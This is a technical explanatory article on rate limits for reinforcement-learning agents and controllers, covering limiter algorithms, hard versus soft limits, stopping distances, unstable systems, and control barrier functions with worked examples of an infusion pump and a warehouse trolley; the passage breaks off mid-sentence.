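# Limits on how fast an AI agent may change its actions

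## What does it mean to limit how fast an agent changes its actions?

A rate limit, which engineers also call a slew limit, caps how much a controlled quantity may change in a given time, without restricting how large it may eventually become. A ship's autopilot under a rate limit can still turn the rudder all the way to one side, but only at a limited number of degrees per second. A drug pump can still reach its highest dose, but only gradually.

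Often the hardware imposes the limit. The output voltage of an operational amplifier, a standard part of analogue circuits, can rise only as fast as the available current charges an internal capacitor. Engineers also add rate limits on purpose, and Sachs (2014), in *Slew Rate Limiters*, explains why using the example of closing a door. This normally takes about a second. Closing the door in a fifth of a second takes five times the force, makes more noise, may damage the hinge or the hand, and leaves the person with less control over the motion. Many people could close it that fast but don't, because these problems start before the arm reaches its top speed. A deliberate rate limit keeps a machine below the speed at which such problems start.

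Researchers now put the same kind of limit on software that has learned its behaviour from experience, and they describe it using terms from reinforcement learning.

### Agents, states and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* separates the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment, which is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and it is now often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run.

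Sutton and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment closer to the agent than most people would. They count a robot's own motors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. By the same rule, a device that limits the policy's commands before they reach the motor is also part of the environment.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for the rewards, and usually a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto interpret this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future.

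Drug dosing is one example. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built an MDP from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has 716 patient states and 25 actions, each a combination of an amount of intravenous fluid and an amount of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each step covers four hours. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected reward is its survival rate, which is 0.78 for actions picked at random and 0.88 for the best policy in the model. Choudhary and colleagues offer the model for testing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice. The model does not limit how much the dose can change from one step to the next, so a policy that depends only on the current state can change the vasopressor dose abruptly.

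### Four limits on one pump

Suppose a policy controls an infusion pump. Every five minutes, it reads the patient's monitors and requests a dose from 0 (off) to 1.0 (full flow). The dose the pump actually applies at step t is u_t.

A magnitude limit caps the size of the action, so |u_t| ≤ U, where U = 1.0 on this pump. A rate limit caps the change from one step to the next, so |u_t − u_(t−1)| ≤ δ, where δ = 0.05 on this pump. A frequency cap limits how many actions the agent may take in a period, whatever their size. A cumulative budget limits the total change, or the total effect, over a long period. The table gives a setting on the pump for each of these, though the last two settings are only illustrative.

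| Limit | What it caps | Setting on the pump | What the controller must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude limit | Size of the dose | Never above 1.0 | Nothing |
| Rate limit | Change between steps | At most 0.05 per five-minute step | The last dose |
| Frequency cap | Number of dose changes | At most four an hour | When the recent changes happened |
| Cumulative budget | Total drug over a day | Equivalent of 12 hours at full flow | The running total |

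An agent can easily satisfy some of these limits while breaking others. Raising the dose from 0 to 0.8 in one step and holding it there for an hour breaks only the rate limit. A dose that alternates between 0.50 and 0.55 at every step stays within the rate limit all day, but it changes twelve times an hour and over 24 hours adds up to the equivalent of 12.6 hours at full flow.

A rate limit is defined per unit of time, but the controller works in steps. The permitted change per step is therefore the rate multiplied by the length of the step, as Sachs sets out. For the pump, 0.05 per five-minute step is 0.01 per minute. If a technician shortens the step to one minute but leaves the per-step limit δ at 0.05, the dose can rise five times as fast.

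When an agent controls several things at once, each needs its own δ. On the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, the hip joints may move 2.2 times as fast as the ankles, according to *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026).

### The limiter as an algorithm

Call the dose the policy requests v_t. The limiter then does three things at every step:

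1. It subtracts the last applied dose from the request, which gives the requested change, v_t − u_(t−1).
2. It clips that change: anything above δ becomes δ, and anything below −δ becomes −δ.
3. It adds the clipped change to the last applied dose, applies the result and stores it for next time.

The limiter computes u_t = u_(t−1) + clip(v_t − u_(t−1), −δ, δ), where v_t is the requested action, u_t is the output, and δ is the largest change allowed per step. A second clip can then limit the output's magnitude. Sachs implements this in a few lines of C, but his first version has a bug. If the request and the last output differ by more than 32,767 counts, the subtraction overflows a 16-bit integer and the limiter computes the wrong change.

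Suppose the pump is at 0 and the policy requests 0.8 at every step. At the first step the requested change is 0.8, which the limiter clips to 0.05, so the pump applies 0.05. At the second step the requested change is 0.75, which the limiter again clips to 0.05, so the dose rises to 0.10. The dose keeps rising by 0.05 per step until the sixteenth step, when the previous dose is 0.75, the requested change is exactly 0.05, and the dose reaches 0.80. At five minutes per step, this takes 80 minutes. For the first fifteen steps the pump is in rate saturation, meaning that the requested change exceeds the limit and the applied action lags behind the request.

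A request for 0.4 would have taken 40 minutes. The time a rate limiter takes is proportional to the size of the change, whereas an ordinary linear smoothing filter takes the same time to cover a given fraction of any jump. The limiter also leaves changes of 0.05 or less unaltered, so it has no visible effect on days when all the requested changes are that small. The limit applies to reductions too, so a request to go from 0.8 back to 0 takes another 80 minutes unless the designer sets a separate, larger limit for reductions.

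### Why the previous action belongs in the state

Suppose the monitors show identical readings on two occasions and the policy outputs 0.8 both times. If the pump was off, the patient gets 0.05. If it was running at 0.75, the patient gets 0.80. The result depends on the pump's previous rate, which the policy can't see. The same readings and policy output can therefore lead to different outcomes, so the process is no longer Markov if "state" means the monitor readings alone.

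Chess and Go have the same problem. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, notes in a footnote that they are strictly MDPs only without their rules against repetition, such as the ko rule in Go. Under those rules, the legal moves depend on earlier positions as well as the current board.

The remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. Liao and colleagues define an augmented state, the pair (s_t, u_(t−1)), and prove that it restores the Markov property. The next augmented state consists of s_(t+1), whose probabilities depend only on s_t and the applied action u_t, and of u_t itself, so nothing older affects it. For the pump, this adds one number to the policy's input. Training can then produce a policy that starts raising the dose early, because the input now shows how far away the higher dose is.

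Enforcing frequency caps and budgets requires remembering other information, shown in the table's last column. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) covers the general case, in which certain sequences of actions are unsafe. It describes these sequences with a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. At each state, a supervisor disables actions so that the agent never completes an unsafe sequence.

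### Limits on training are something else

Reinforcement learning also has trust-region methods, which limit how far one training update may move the policy, because too large an update can ruin it. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that one such method, TRPO, requires the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to stay at or below δ. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and this δ is unrelated to the pump's 0.05. PPO, which is more common, clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, which is different from the clipping described earlier. *TROLL* (2025) applies a trust region to language models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

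All of these compare two versions of a policy, whereas a rate limit compares two successive actions, whichever policy requested them. Without a rate limit, a policy trained through a thousand tiny updates may still swing the pump between 0 and 1.0 every five minutes. With one, a hospital could replace the pump's entire policy overnight and the dose would still change by at most 0.05 per step.

### Hard limits, soft limits and where they sit

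A hard limit is one that no output of the policy can break. A soft limit penalizes violations, so a policy will break it if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Whether a limit is hard or soft depends largely on where the designer places it.

The reward is the easiest place to put such a limit. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot arm that receives a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. (The same chapter later advises that rewards should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it, which the example doesn't quite follow.) The form of the penalty matters. Suppose the pump's designer sets the penalty at λ times the size of each dose change. The jump from 0 to 0.8 and the sixteen-step climb then both incur a total penalty of 0.8λ, so, discounting aside, the penalty gives no reason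 to go slowly. If the penalty is instead λ times the square of each change, the total is 0.64λ for the jump and 0.04λ for the climb.

Real cost rules have gaps of this sort. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) tests a hand-written rule for sepsis, a soft cumulative budget that assigns a cost of 1 when a patient receives more than 2,000 millilitres of fluid in four hours. The cost at 3,000 millilitres is also 1, so fluid beyond the threshold adds no further cost, a flaw the paper itself points out. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that penalties on changes of action may increase the oscillation they are meant to reduce when rewards are sparse.

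Ahn and colleagues put their own smoothness penalty in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises by adjusting the network. The penalty is the average squared difference between the policy's action in one state and its action in the next. Its weight starts at zero and grows steadily through training, so that the policy can learn to earn reward first and to do so smoothly later. This is still a soft limit. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) observes that penalties in the loss don't change the running policy's computations. Once training ends, therefore, nothing prevents an odd sensor reading from causing a large jump in dose.

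Some limits built into the network's architecture are hard and others are not. Some designs bound the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output can change for a given change in its input. This limits the action's speed only in proportion to how fast the readings change, so a jump in a monitor's reading can still make the dose jump. Other designs build the permitted range into the final layer. Liao and colleagues take the network's raw output x, pass it through x/√(1 + x²), which always lies between −1 and 1, multiply by δ and add the previous action. Near the ends of the action's range, they shrink the multiplier so that the magnitude limit holds as well. This rate limit is hard because no value of x can break it. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen rescale the policy's output to fit bounds that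 depend on the state. If the state includes the previous dose, a rate limit is a special case of their method.

Finally, a filter can apply the limit after the policy proposes an action. The three-step limiter above is the simplest such filter. More elaborate safety filters replace a proposed action with the nearest one that meets a set of safety conditions. A correctly built filter enforces a hard limit on any policy, including one that nobody can interpret.

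Clipping can reduce performance, though, if training doesn't account for it. Liao and colleagues compared two ways of training simulated robots whose actions were clipped to the same rate limits. In one, the part of the learner that estimates long-run reward took the clipping into account. In the other, it assumed that requested actions took effect unchanged. On a two-legged running robot, accounting for the clipping gave an average score of 3,796 over five training runs, compared with 1,798 for ignoring it. On a humanoid with 17 controlled joints, the scores were nearly equal, at 5,204 and 5,191. Both methods were baselines for a third that Liao and colleagues were proposing, so they had little stake in which of the two scored higher.

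## What can a rate limit guarantee by itself?

A hard rate limit guarantees a delay. If the action is now at u_0 and harm begins at some higher level H, a limit of δ per step means the action needs at least (H − u_0)/δ steps to reach H. The infusion pump's limit is 0.05 per five-minute step. If the pump is running at 0.2, the right dose, and 0.7 would harm the patient, the dose can't reach 0.7 in fewer than ten steps, or 50 minutes, however badly the policy malfunctions. Without the limiter, it could get there in one step.

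This bound depends only on the limiter's arithmetic and covers only the 50 minutes. If the policy keeps requesting 0.7, the dose eventually reaches 0.7. The bound also covers only harm that depends on the current dose, so a drug that builds up in the body could injure the patient at doses well below H.

The rate limit delays the applied dose, but the request may still jump to 0.7 at the first step, so an alarm that monitors requests could go off 50 minutes before the dose becomes harmful. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of control methods, recommends that any guarantee for a limited actuator specify whether it covers the requested or the applied action, what the magnitude and rate limits are, and how long saturation may last.

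### The limit also slows the reversal

The delay a rate limit creates helps only if someone uses it to intervene, and the limiter slows the correction too. Suppose the policy starts requesting a dose of 0.7 when the right dose is still 0.2, and a nurse notices after d steps and resets the request to 0.2. By then the dose has risen by dδ, and it takes another d steps to come back down. The total excess over the episode is δd², as long as the nurse acts before the dose reaches 0.7. Without a limiter, the dose is 0.5 too high at every step until the nurse acts, and then it returns to 0.2 immediately.

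| Nurse acts after | Excess drug with the rate limit | Excess drug without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes at full flow | 10 minutes at full flow |
| 50 minutes | 25 minutes at full flow | 25 minutes at full flow |
| 100 minutes | 50 minutes at full flow | 50 minutes at full flow |

If the nurse takes as long to notice as the dose takes to climb, the limiter doesn't reduce the total amount of drug given, because slowing the dose's fall adds as much as slowing its rise held back. The limiter may do worse than the table suggests, since a gradual climb can be harder to notice than a jump.

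A separate, faster limit for reductions fixes much of this. If the pump can drop straight back to 0.2, the excess after 50 minutes falls from the equivalent of 25 minutes at full flow to about 14. This works when only one direction is dangerous. A ship's rudder can cause trouble on either side, so a limit that allows fast corrections to the left also allows fast mistakes in that direction.

### Stopping distance

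In many systems the action sets how fast something moves, and the harm depends on where it ends up. For example, a controller might set the speed u of a warehouse trolley at position x, so that x' = u (the prime means rate of change over time). A rate limit r on the speed limits acceleration and braking. From speed u, the trolley needs at least u/r seconds to stop. If it brakes at the full limit, its average speed while braking is u/2, so it travels u²/(2r) before stopping.

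A trolley moving at 2 metres per second can stop in 1 metre under a fast limit of 2 m/s², but needs 20 metres under a slow limit of 0.1 m/s². Doubling the speed quadruples both distances.

A low limit does keep a faulty controller from accelerating much before someone intervenes. Suppose the controller fails at 2 m/s and accelerates as hard as the limit allows, and an operator takes a second to start braking. The total distance travelled before stopping is u²/(2r) + 2uT + rT², where u is the speed at failure, r is the limit on both acceleration and braking, and T is the operator's delay.

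| Rate limit (m/s²) | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Total distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 24.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 12 | 14.2 |

If nothing else caps the speed, the distance is shortest at r = u/(√2·T), about 1.4 m/s² here, and tightening the limit past that point makes the fault more dangerous. If a magnitude limit holds the trolley to 3 m/s, the distance keeps falling as the rate limit is loosened, to 3.4 metres at 10 m/s². In that case the magnitude limit contains the fault, and the rate limit only lengthens the stop.

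Whether 20 metres is acceptable depends on the distance to the wall, which the limiter has no information about. Thomas, He and Sentis (2018), in *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, draw the largest region in which a system like the trolley can remain safe, given limits on position, speed and acceleration. Near the wall, the system is inside that region only if the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance, u²/(2r). Their ideal safety controller would leave the system alone inside the region and apply the full permitted correction at its edge.

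Being short of the wall is therefore not enough for safety. A trolley one metre from the wall and moving at 2 m/s under the slow limit is in an acceptable position but will still crash. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, make the general point for limits on an action's size that a controller may be able to keep the system only within a smaller part of the safe set. Control barrier functions build that kind of condition into the controller, and *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) combines one with magnitude and rate limits in a single filter.

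### Systems that don't run away

The trolley stays where it is once it stops. Other systems drift back to rest on their own or move ever further from it, and this difference matters most for how a rate limit affects them. The simplest model is x' = ax + u, where x is the distance from the desired state and u is the corrective action. Without correction, a disturbance dies out if a is negative, persists if a is zero, as with the trolley, and grows if a is positive.

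Larger linear systems have several such growth rates, the real parts of numbers called eigenvalues. In *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback*, Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour (2016) study systems that have no positive growth rates and that some controller could stabilise without limits. They prove that for any positive limits on the size of the action and how fast it changes, however small, some controller can still bring the system to rest from every starting state.

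That is encouraging for slow limits, but the theorem promises less than it may seem to. It gives no deadline and doesn't rule out a detour through dangerous states on the way, so the trolley satisfies its conditions and can still hit the wall. It also concerns a controller built for the limits. Clipping the output of an existing controller is another matter. *Global stabilization of classes of linear control systems* (2015) notes that clipping even the size of a linear controller's output fails to stabilise chains of three or more integrators from every start. (An integrator is a stage whose output accumulates its input, as position accumulates speed.)

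A controller that respects a magnitude limit may still break every rate limit. Laporte and colleagues give the example of a simple oscillator with a controller whose output never exceeds a fixed size. The farther from rest the oscillator starts, the faster that output has to change, with no upper bound.

Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, found a similar problem with adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to an aircraft whose properties are partly unknown. Earlier designs had been proved stable without accounting for actuator limits, and they became unstable in simulations that included those limits. The rate limiter adds a lag, which Gaudio and colleagues had to include in their model of the aircraft before they could prove that the system's motion stays bounded.

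### Systems that run away

Now let a be positive, as for a broomstick balanced on a hand, which falls faster the further it tilts. The action starts at zero and can't exceed U in size or change faster than r. A gust pushes the system to x_0. How large can x_0 be before no controller can bring the system back?

Multiplying x' = ax + u by e^(−at) and integrating gives

e^(−at)·x(t) = x_0 + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−as)·u(s) ds.

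If the right-hand side settles at a positive value, x grows exponentially. The controller therefore needs an integral negative enough to cancel x_0. The factor e^(−as) shrinks over time, so a push that comes late counts for less. The best the controller can do is to push back as hard as possible as early as possible: u falls at rate r until it reaches −U, at time U/r, and stays there. The integral then has two parts:

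∫₀^(U/r) rs·e^(−as) ds + ∫_(U/r)^∞ U·e^(−as) ds = (r/a²)(1 − e^(−aU/r)).

A controller can recover from any disturbance smaller than this. Beyond it, the system runs away whatever the controller does. With a = U = 1, the results are:

| Rate limit r | Time to reach full action | Largest recoverable disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.43 |
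| 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 |

As r grows, the recoverable disturbance approaches U/a, the value that the magnitude limit alone would allow. When r is large, it falls short of U/a by about U²/(2r), which is the stopping distance from speed U at deceleration r. When r is small, the recoverable disturbance is about r/a², which does not depend on U. At r = 0.2, doubling the actuator's strength raises the recoverable disturbance only from 0.199 to 0.200, because the system has run away before the extra strength becomes available.

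These figures are for a controller that reacts instantly. If the controller does nothing for a time T, the disturbance grows by a factor of e^(aT). With r = 0.5, a delay of T = 1 reduces the largest recoverable disturbance from 0.43 to 0.16.

They also assume that the action starts at zero. A faulty policy may have been pushing the wrong way, and the limiter then makes its successor undo that push gradually. Running the same integral from a different starting action shows that, with r = 0.5, no controller can recover once u has reached about 0.47 in the wrong direction, even if x is still zero. With r = 10, a controller can recover from x = 0 whatever the current action is.

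Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, reached the same qualitative conclusion in *Respect the Unstable*, the text of a 1989 lecture. He argues that when an unstable system is far enough from rest, its tendency to diverge exceeds any correction a bounded controller can make, so no such controller can stabilise it from every starting state. He adds that this holds for rate limits as well as magnitude limits. This is consistent with the formula, under which even a controller with unlimited strength can recover only from disturbances up to r/a².

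The null-controllable region is the set of states from which some permitted action can return the system to rest. Zhao and Xue (2005), in *Null-controllable region of linear systems with input amplitude and rate constraints*, study this region for linear systems with limits on both the size of the action and how fast it can change. The one-variable calculation also works for larger systems with a single unstable mode, because a change of coordinates separates that mode from the rest. *Effects of joint rate and displacement constraints on stability regions* uses such coordinates for an unstable aircraft. Hanson and Stengel (1984), in *Effects of displacement and rate saturation*, estimate the stability limits that saturation imposes on such aircraft.

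An actual controller usually guarantees less than the whole region. Köse and Jabbari, in *Rate and Magnitude-Bounded Actuators*, design one for an inverted pendulum, with a magnitude limit of 10 and a rate limit of 100. They compute a region around the upright position that the pendulum never leaves as long as disturbances stay below a stated peak. Their controller responds less sharply when the pendulum is far from upright, so that it never reaches either limit. The pendulum's growth rate is about 0.62 and the actuator reaches full strength in 0.1 time units, so by the formula above the rate limit reduces the recoverable range by only about 3%.

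A controller can fail with little warning when the system leaves the region where the controller works. Stein simulated the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings and an instability that grew at a rate of up to 6 per second in some conditions. Small commands produced ordinary responses, though with about 100% overshoot. Larger commands pushed the controls to their rate limit, and a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge. A Saab Gripen prototype had much the same problem in flight in 1989.

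### Chernobyl as a slow correction

Stein's other example is the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At low power, extra steam in that type of reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second from the final rise in power, which means the power was doubling in less than half a second. The automatic controller inserted all three available banks of control rods at their maximum speed, which Stein calls "too little control authority, applied too slowly".

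Stein calls this reading very simplified, and slowness was not the only fault. IAEA (1993), a revised account from the UN's nuclear agency, shifted the emphasis from the operators' actions to the faulty design of the control rods. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, when the rods entered the core after a shutdown signal, they at first added to the reaction in its lower part. The correction therefore began in the wrong direction, which is especially harmful under a rate limit. Speed still mattered. La Radioactivité's *RBMK reactors* reports that insertion had been too slow and that operators of these reactors made it faster after the accident.

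The accident also suggests that delay alone is not enough. Operators had switched off some automatic shutdown circuits. Stein argues that with those circuits working, there would have been enough time to shut the reactor down even late in the sequence of events.

### Which systems gain from a rate limit

For a stable system, the inspection schedule sets the upper bound on δ. If a nurse checks the pump every 30 minutes, or six steps, the dose can rise by 6δ between checks. To keep it below 0.7 from a start of 0.2, δ must be less than about 0.083, so the pump's setting of 0.05 is low enough. If nobody checks, the dose can eventually reach 0.7 with any positive δ.

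An unstable system instead puts a lower bound on the rate limit r, which must be at least about 4.7aU to keep 90% of the recoverable range. At that minimum, the actuator goes from zero to full action in about a fifth of the time a disturbance takes to grow 2.7-fold (1/a). For the X-29 at its most unstable, the actuator's move takes about 0.04 seconds. A rate limit that leaves such a system controllable is therefore too fast to give a human supervisor useful warning.

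Rate limits therefore suit stable systems in which harm develops slowly and someone is watching. They don't suit stable systems that sometimes need fast corrections. A patient whose blood pressure suddenly collapses may need a dose of 0.8 immediately, but the rate-limited pump takes 80 minutes to deliver it.

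## How do control barrier functions work when the action can only change slowly?

A control barrier function restricts the permitted action according to the remaining safety margin, such as the warehouse trolley's distance from the wall. A rate limiter doesn't depend on that distance. Many safety filters are built on a control barrier function, and because real actuators also have rate limits, a filter often has to satisfy both constraints. Sometimes it can't, because the barrier requires an action that the actuator cannot reach in time.

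### The barrier condition

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard construction. A designer picks a function of the state, h, that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If the trolley's wall is at x = 1 metre, h can be the remaining distance, 1 − x. The goal is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

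A controller could leave h alone until it reached zero and only then forbid it to fall further, but the trolley would have to stop dead at the wall. The barrier condition restricts it earlier:

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction γ of itself per second, so it stays above h(0)·e^(−γt) and never reaches zero. For the trolley, x' = u and h' = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γ(1 − x). With γ = 1 per second, the trolley may travel at 10 m/s when it is ten metres from the wall and at 0.1 m/s when it is ten centimetres away.

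A function h is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the condition. By the basic theorem, the safe set is then forward invariant under any controller that always satisfies the condition and is Lipschitz continuous in the state, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state.

A safety filter enforces the barrier condition by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. It finds the action u that minimises ‖u − u_req‖², the squared distance from the requested action, subject to the barrier condition and the actuator's limits. When the dynamics have the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the barrier condition is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which takes milliseconds to solve. The trolley's filter can skip the optimisation and apply the requested speed or γ(1 − x), whichever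 is smaller.

The barrier condition and a rate limit each allow some motions that the other forbids. A trolley ten metres from the wall can jump from rest to full speed without breaking the barrier condition. A trolley can also obey the rate limit and still hit the wall, by gaining 0.05 m/s at every step until it gets there.

### Checking whether any action is left

Suppose the trolley's controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can change the speed by at most 0.05 m/s per step, a rate limit of r = 0.5 m/s². The trolley is at x = 0.5 and its last speed was 1 m/s. With γ = 1, the barrier condition requires u ≤ 0.5, but the controller can only reduce the speed to 0.95 m/s in the next step, so the quadratic program has no solution.

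Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for any number of actuators. Write the barrier condition as a·u ≥ b, where a_i is the effect of one unit of actuator i on h' and b is the smallest total effect that satisfies the condition. If steps last T seconds, the change that actuator i can make at this step lies between

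lower_i = max(u_min,i − u_prev,i, −r_i·T) and upper_i = min(u_max,i − u_prev,i, r_i·T),

where u_prev,i is its last applied value. A permitted action exists if and only if

Σ_i max(a_i·lower_i, a_i·upper_i) ≥ b − a·u_prev.

The left side is the largest correction the actuators can make, with each moving as far as it can in the helpful direction, and the right side is the correction still needed. For the trolley, a = −1 and b = −0.5, so a correction of 0.5 is needed but only 0.05 is available.

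The test is useful because a solver that returns no answer may have failed numerically on a problem that has one. Autenrieb and colleagues generated 1,920 solvable problems at random, and a general-purpose solver did not report success on seven of them, all very close to the edge of feasibility. Their algorithm solved all 1,920 and correctly rejected another 640 that had no solution. When one actuator reaches its limit, the algorithm also holds it there and assigns the rest of the correction to the others.

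They warn, however, that passing the test at one moment doesn't ensure that the system can pass it later. For example, the trolley passes at x = 0 and 1 m/s, because with γ = 1 the barrier permits exactly 1 m/s there. One step later it is at x = 0.1, where the barrier permits 0.9 m/s but the trolley can slow only to 0.95 m/s. Even if the controller brakes as hard as it can from then on, the trolley hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s. Garg and colleagues note that researchers often call such filters "myopic", because each quadratic program optimises only the current action.

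In a simulated aircraft, the same filter did work under rate limits. Autenrieb and colleagues capped the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) at 0.24 radians and then commanded 0.39. Four control surfaces could each move at up to 2 radians per second. The angle reached 0.412 radians without the filter, but with it stayed within the cap at every recorded sample, and all 2,200 quadratic programs had solutions. However, the surfaces could go from neutral to full deflection in a quarter of a second, and the filter used the same equations as the simulation, so the result is weak evidence that the filter would work with slow actuators or an inaccurate model.

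### Treating the action as part of the state

The filter with γ = 1 begins to brake too late. To find a value of γ that works, treat the speed u as part of the state, alongside x, and let the controller choose only its rate of change, w = u', with |w| ≤ r. The barrier condition u ≤ γ(1 − x) is now a restriction on the state, and it needs a barrier of its own:

ψ = γ(1 − x) − u ≥ 0.

Differentiating gives ψ' = −γu − w. If the controller sets w = −γu, then ψ doesn't fall. The actuator can brake this hard only if γu ≤ r, and for that to hold at every speed up to u_max,

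γ ≤ r/u_max.

With r = 0.5 and u_max = 1, the largest workable γ is 0.5. In the step-by-step version, the permitted speed falls by 5% at each step, from 1 to 0.95 to 0.9025 and so on. The first change is the largest, and it equals the actuator's limit of 0.05 per step.

In exchange, the filter has to act sooner. It first intervenes when u = γ(1 − x), at a distance of u/γ from the wall. At top speed and the largest workable γ, this distance is u_max²/r, twice the stopping distance.

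| Rate limit r (m/s²) | Largest workable γ (per second) | Filter steps in at (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |

(All rows are for a top speed of 1 m/s.)

The factor of two comes from choosing a straight line for α. With α(h) = √(2rh), the filter would start braking only when the remaining distance equalled the stopping distance, and would then brake at the full limit until it stopped. But this curve is infinitely steep at h = 0, which violates the smoothness conditions of several of the theorems below, and it leaves no margin for a sampling delay or a weak brake.

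Lowering γ also helps only if it is done in advance. A trolley already at x = 0.5 and moving at 1 m/s needs a metre to stop and has only half a metre, so lowering γ at that point does nothing for it. This kind of guarantee covers only systems that start in the smaller set where h and ψ are both at least zero.

In 2020, Ames and colleagues introduced the term integral control barrier function for functions like ψ that depend on both the state and the action. In their scheme, an existing control law sets how fast the action changes, and a filter adds the smallest correction to that rate that keeps ψ' ≥ −α(ψ). Their theorem assumes that the system starts with ψ ≥ 0 and that ψ' ≥ −α(ψ) already holds wherever the correction has no effect on ψ. For the trolley, the correction always affects ψ, so the theorem applies for every γ. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the correction, so a trolley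 with a real rate limit still needs γ ≤ r/u_max.

### Filtered barrier functions

A barrier filter can cause abrupt actions. As a vehicle approaches an obstacle at an awkward angle, the steering that satisfies the barrier condition may change faster than any fixed bound. The basic theorem assumes a Lipschitz controller, but solving a quadratic program at each step doesn't guarantee that the controller is Lipschitz.

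Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, address this by placing a smoothing stage between the quadratic program and the actuator. The program chooses a signal ν, and the applied action u follows it according to u' = (ν − u)/τ, where τ sets how sluggishly it follows. They then impose the barrier condition on the smoothed action u, which is what the system receives, and add two further barriers that keep u between u_min and u_max. With linear α, these last two require

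−κ(u − u_min) ≤ u' ≤ κ(u_max − u),

so u can never change faster than κ(u_max − u_min). The time constant τ doesn't appear in this bound, although Liu and colleagues found that larger values tended to give smoother motion.

This is a hard rate limit, and near the ends of the range it is tighter than the clipping limiter. For the infusion pump, whose dose runs from 0 to 1, a maximum rate of 0.01 per minute means κ = 0.01. The permitted rise shrinks as the dose grows, and at a dose of 0.8 it is 0.002 per minute. Going from 0 to 0.8 takes at least 161 minutes, compared with 80 for the clipping limiter.

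The guarantee requires that the system and the smoothing stage start inside all the sets that the barriers define, that ν be Lipschitz continuous, and that a single ν satisfy all the barriers at every moment. Liu and colleagues assume the last condition without proving it, so the feasibility problem remains. On the trolley, with speeds from 0 to u_max, the safety barrier may require braking at γu while the smoothing barriers allow at most κu, so they are compatible only if γ ≤ κ. Since the rate bound is r = κ·u_max, this is again the condition γ ≤ r/u_max.

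Liu and colleagues simulated a wheeled vehicle steering around a circular obstacle. They compared their method with an ordinary barrier filter and with one whose objective also penalised the squared change in action. Their method steered most smoothly. The penalty barely improved smoothness, and when the vehicle started at a heading of 15 degrees, the penalised program had no solution partway through the run, though it completed the run from 30 degrees. Because a penalty changes only the objective, not which actions are permitted in a given state, the gentler steering must have led the vehicle to a state where no action was permitted.

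The main comparison used a time constant of 0.002 seconds, far shorter than the controller's 0.1-second step, so it shows smoother steering but doesn't test a slow actuator.

### Turning limits on the action into limits on the state

The trolley has one barrier and one actuator. A robot may have a dozen constraints on its position, speed and motors, and there may be no action that satisfies all of them, even if each can be satisfied alone. *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) proposed merging the constraints into a single barrier, and *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) gave the full proofs.

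Their method also places a dynamic stage before the actuator, for example u' = −au + aû, where the filter chooses û. Since u is now part of the state, a limit on u becomes a limit on the state, and the designer can write it as a barrier like any other. A soft minimum then combines all the barriers:

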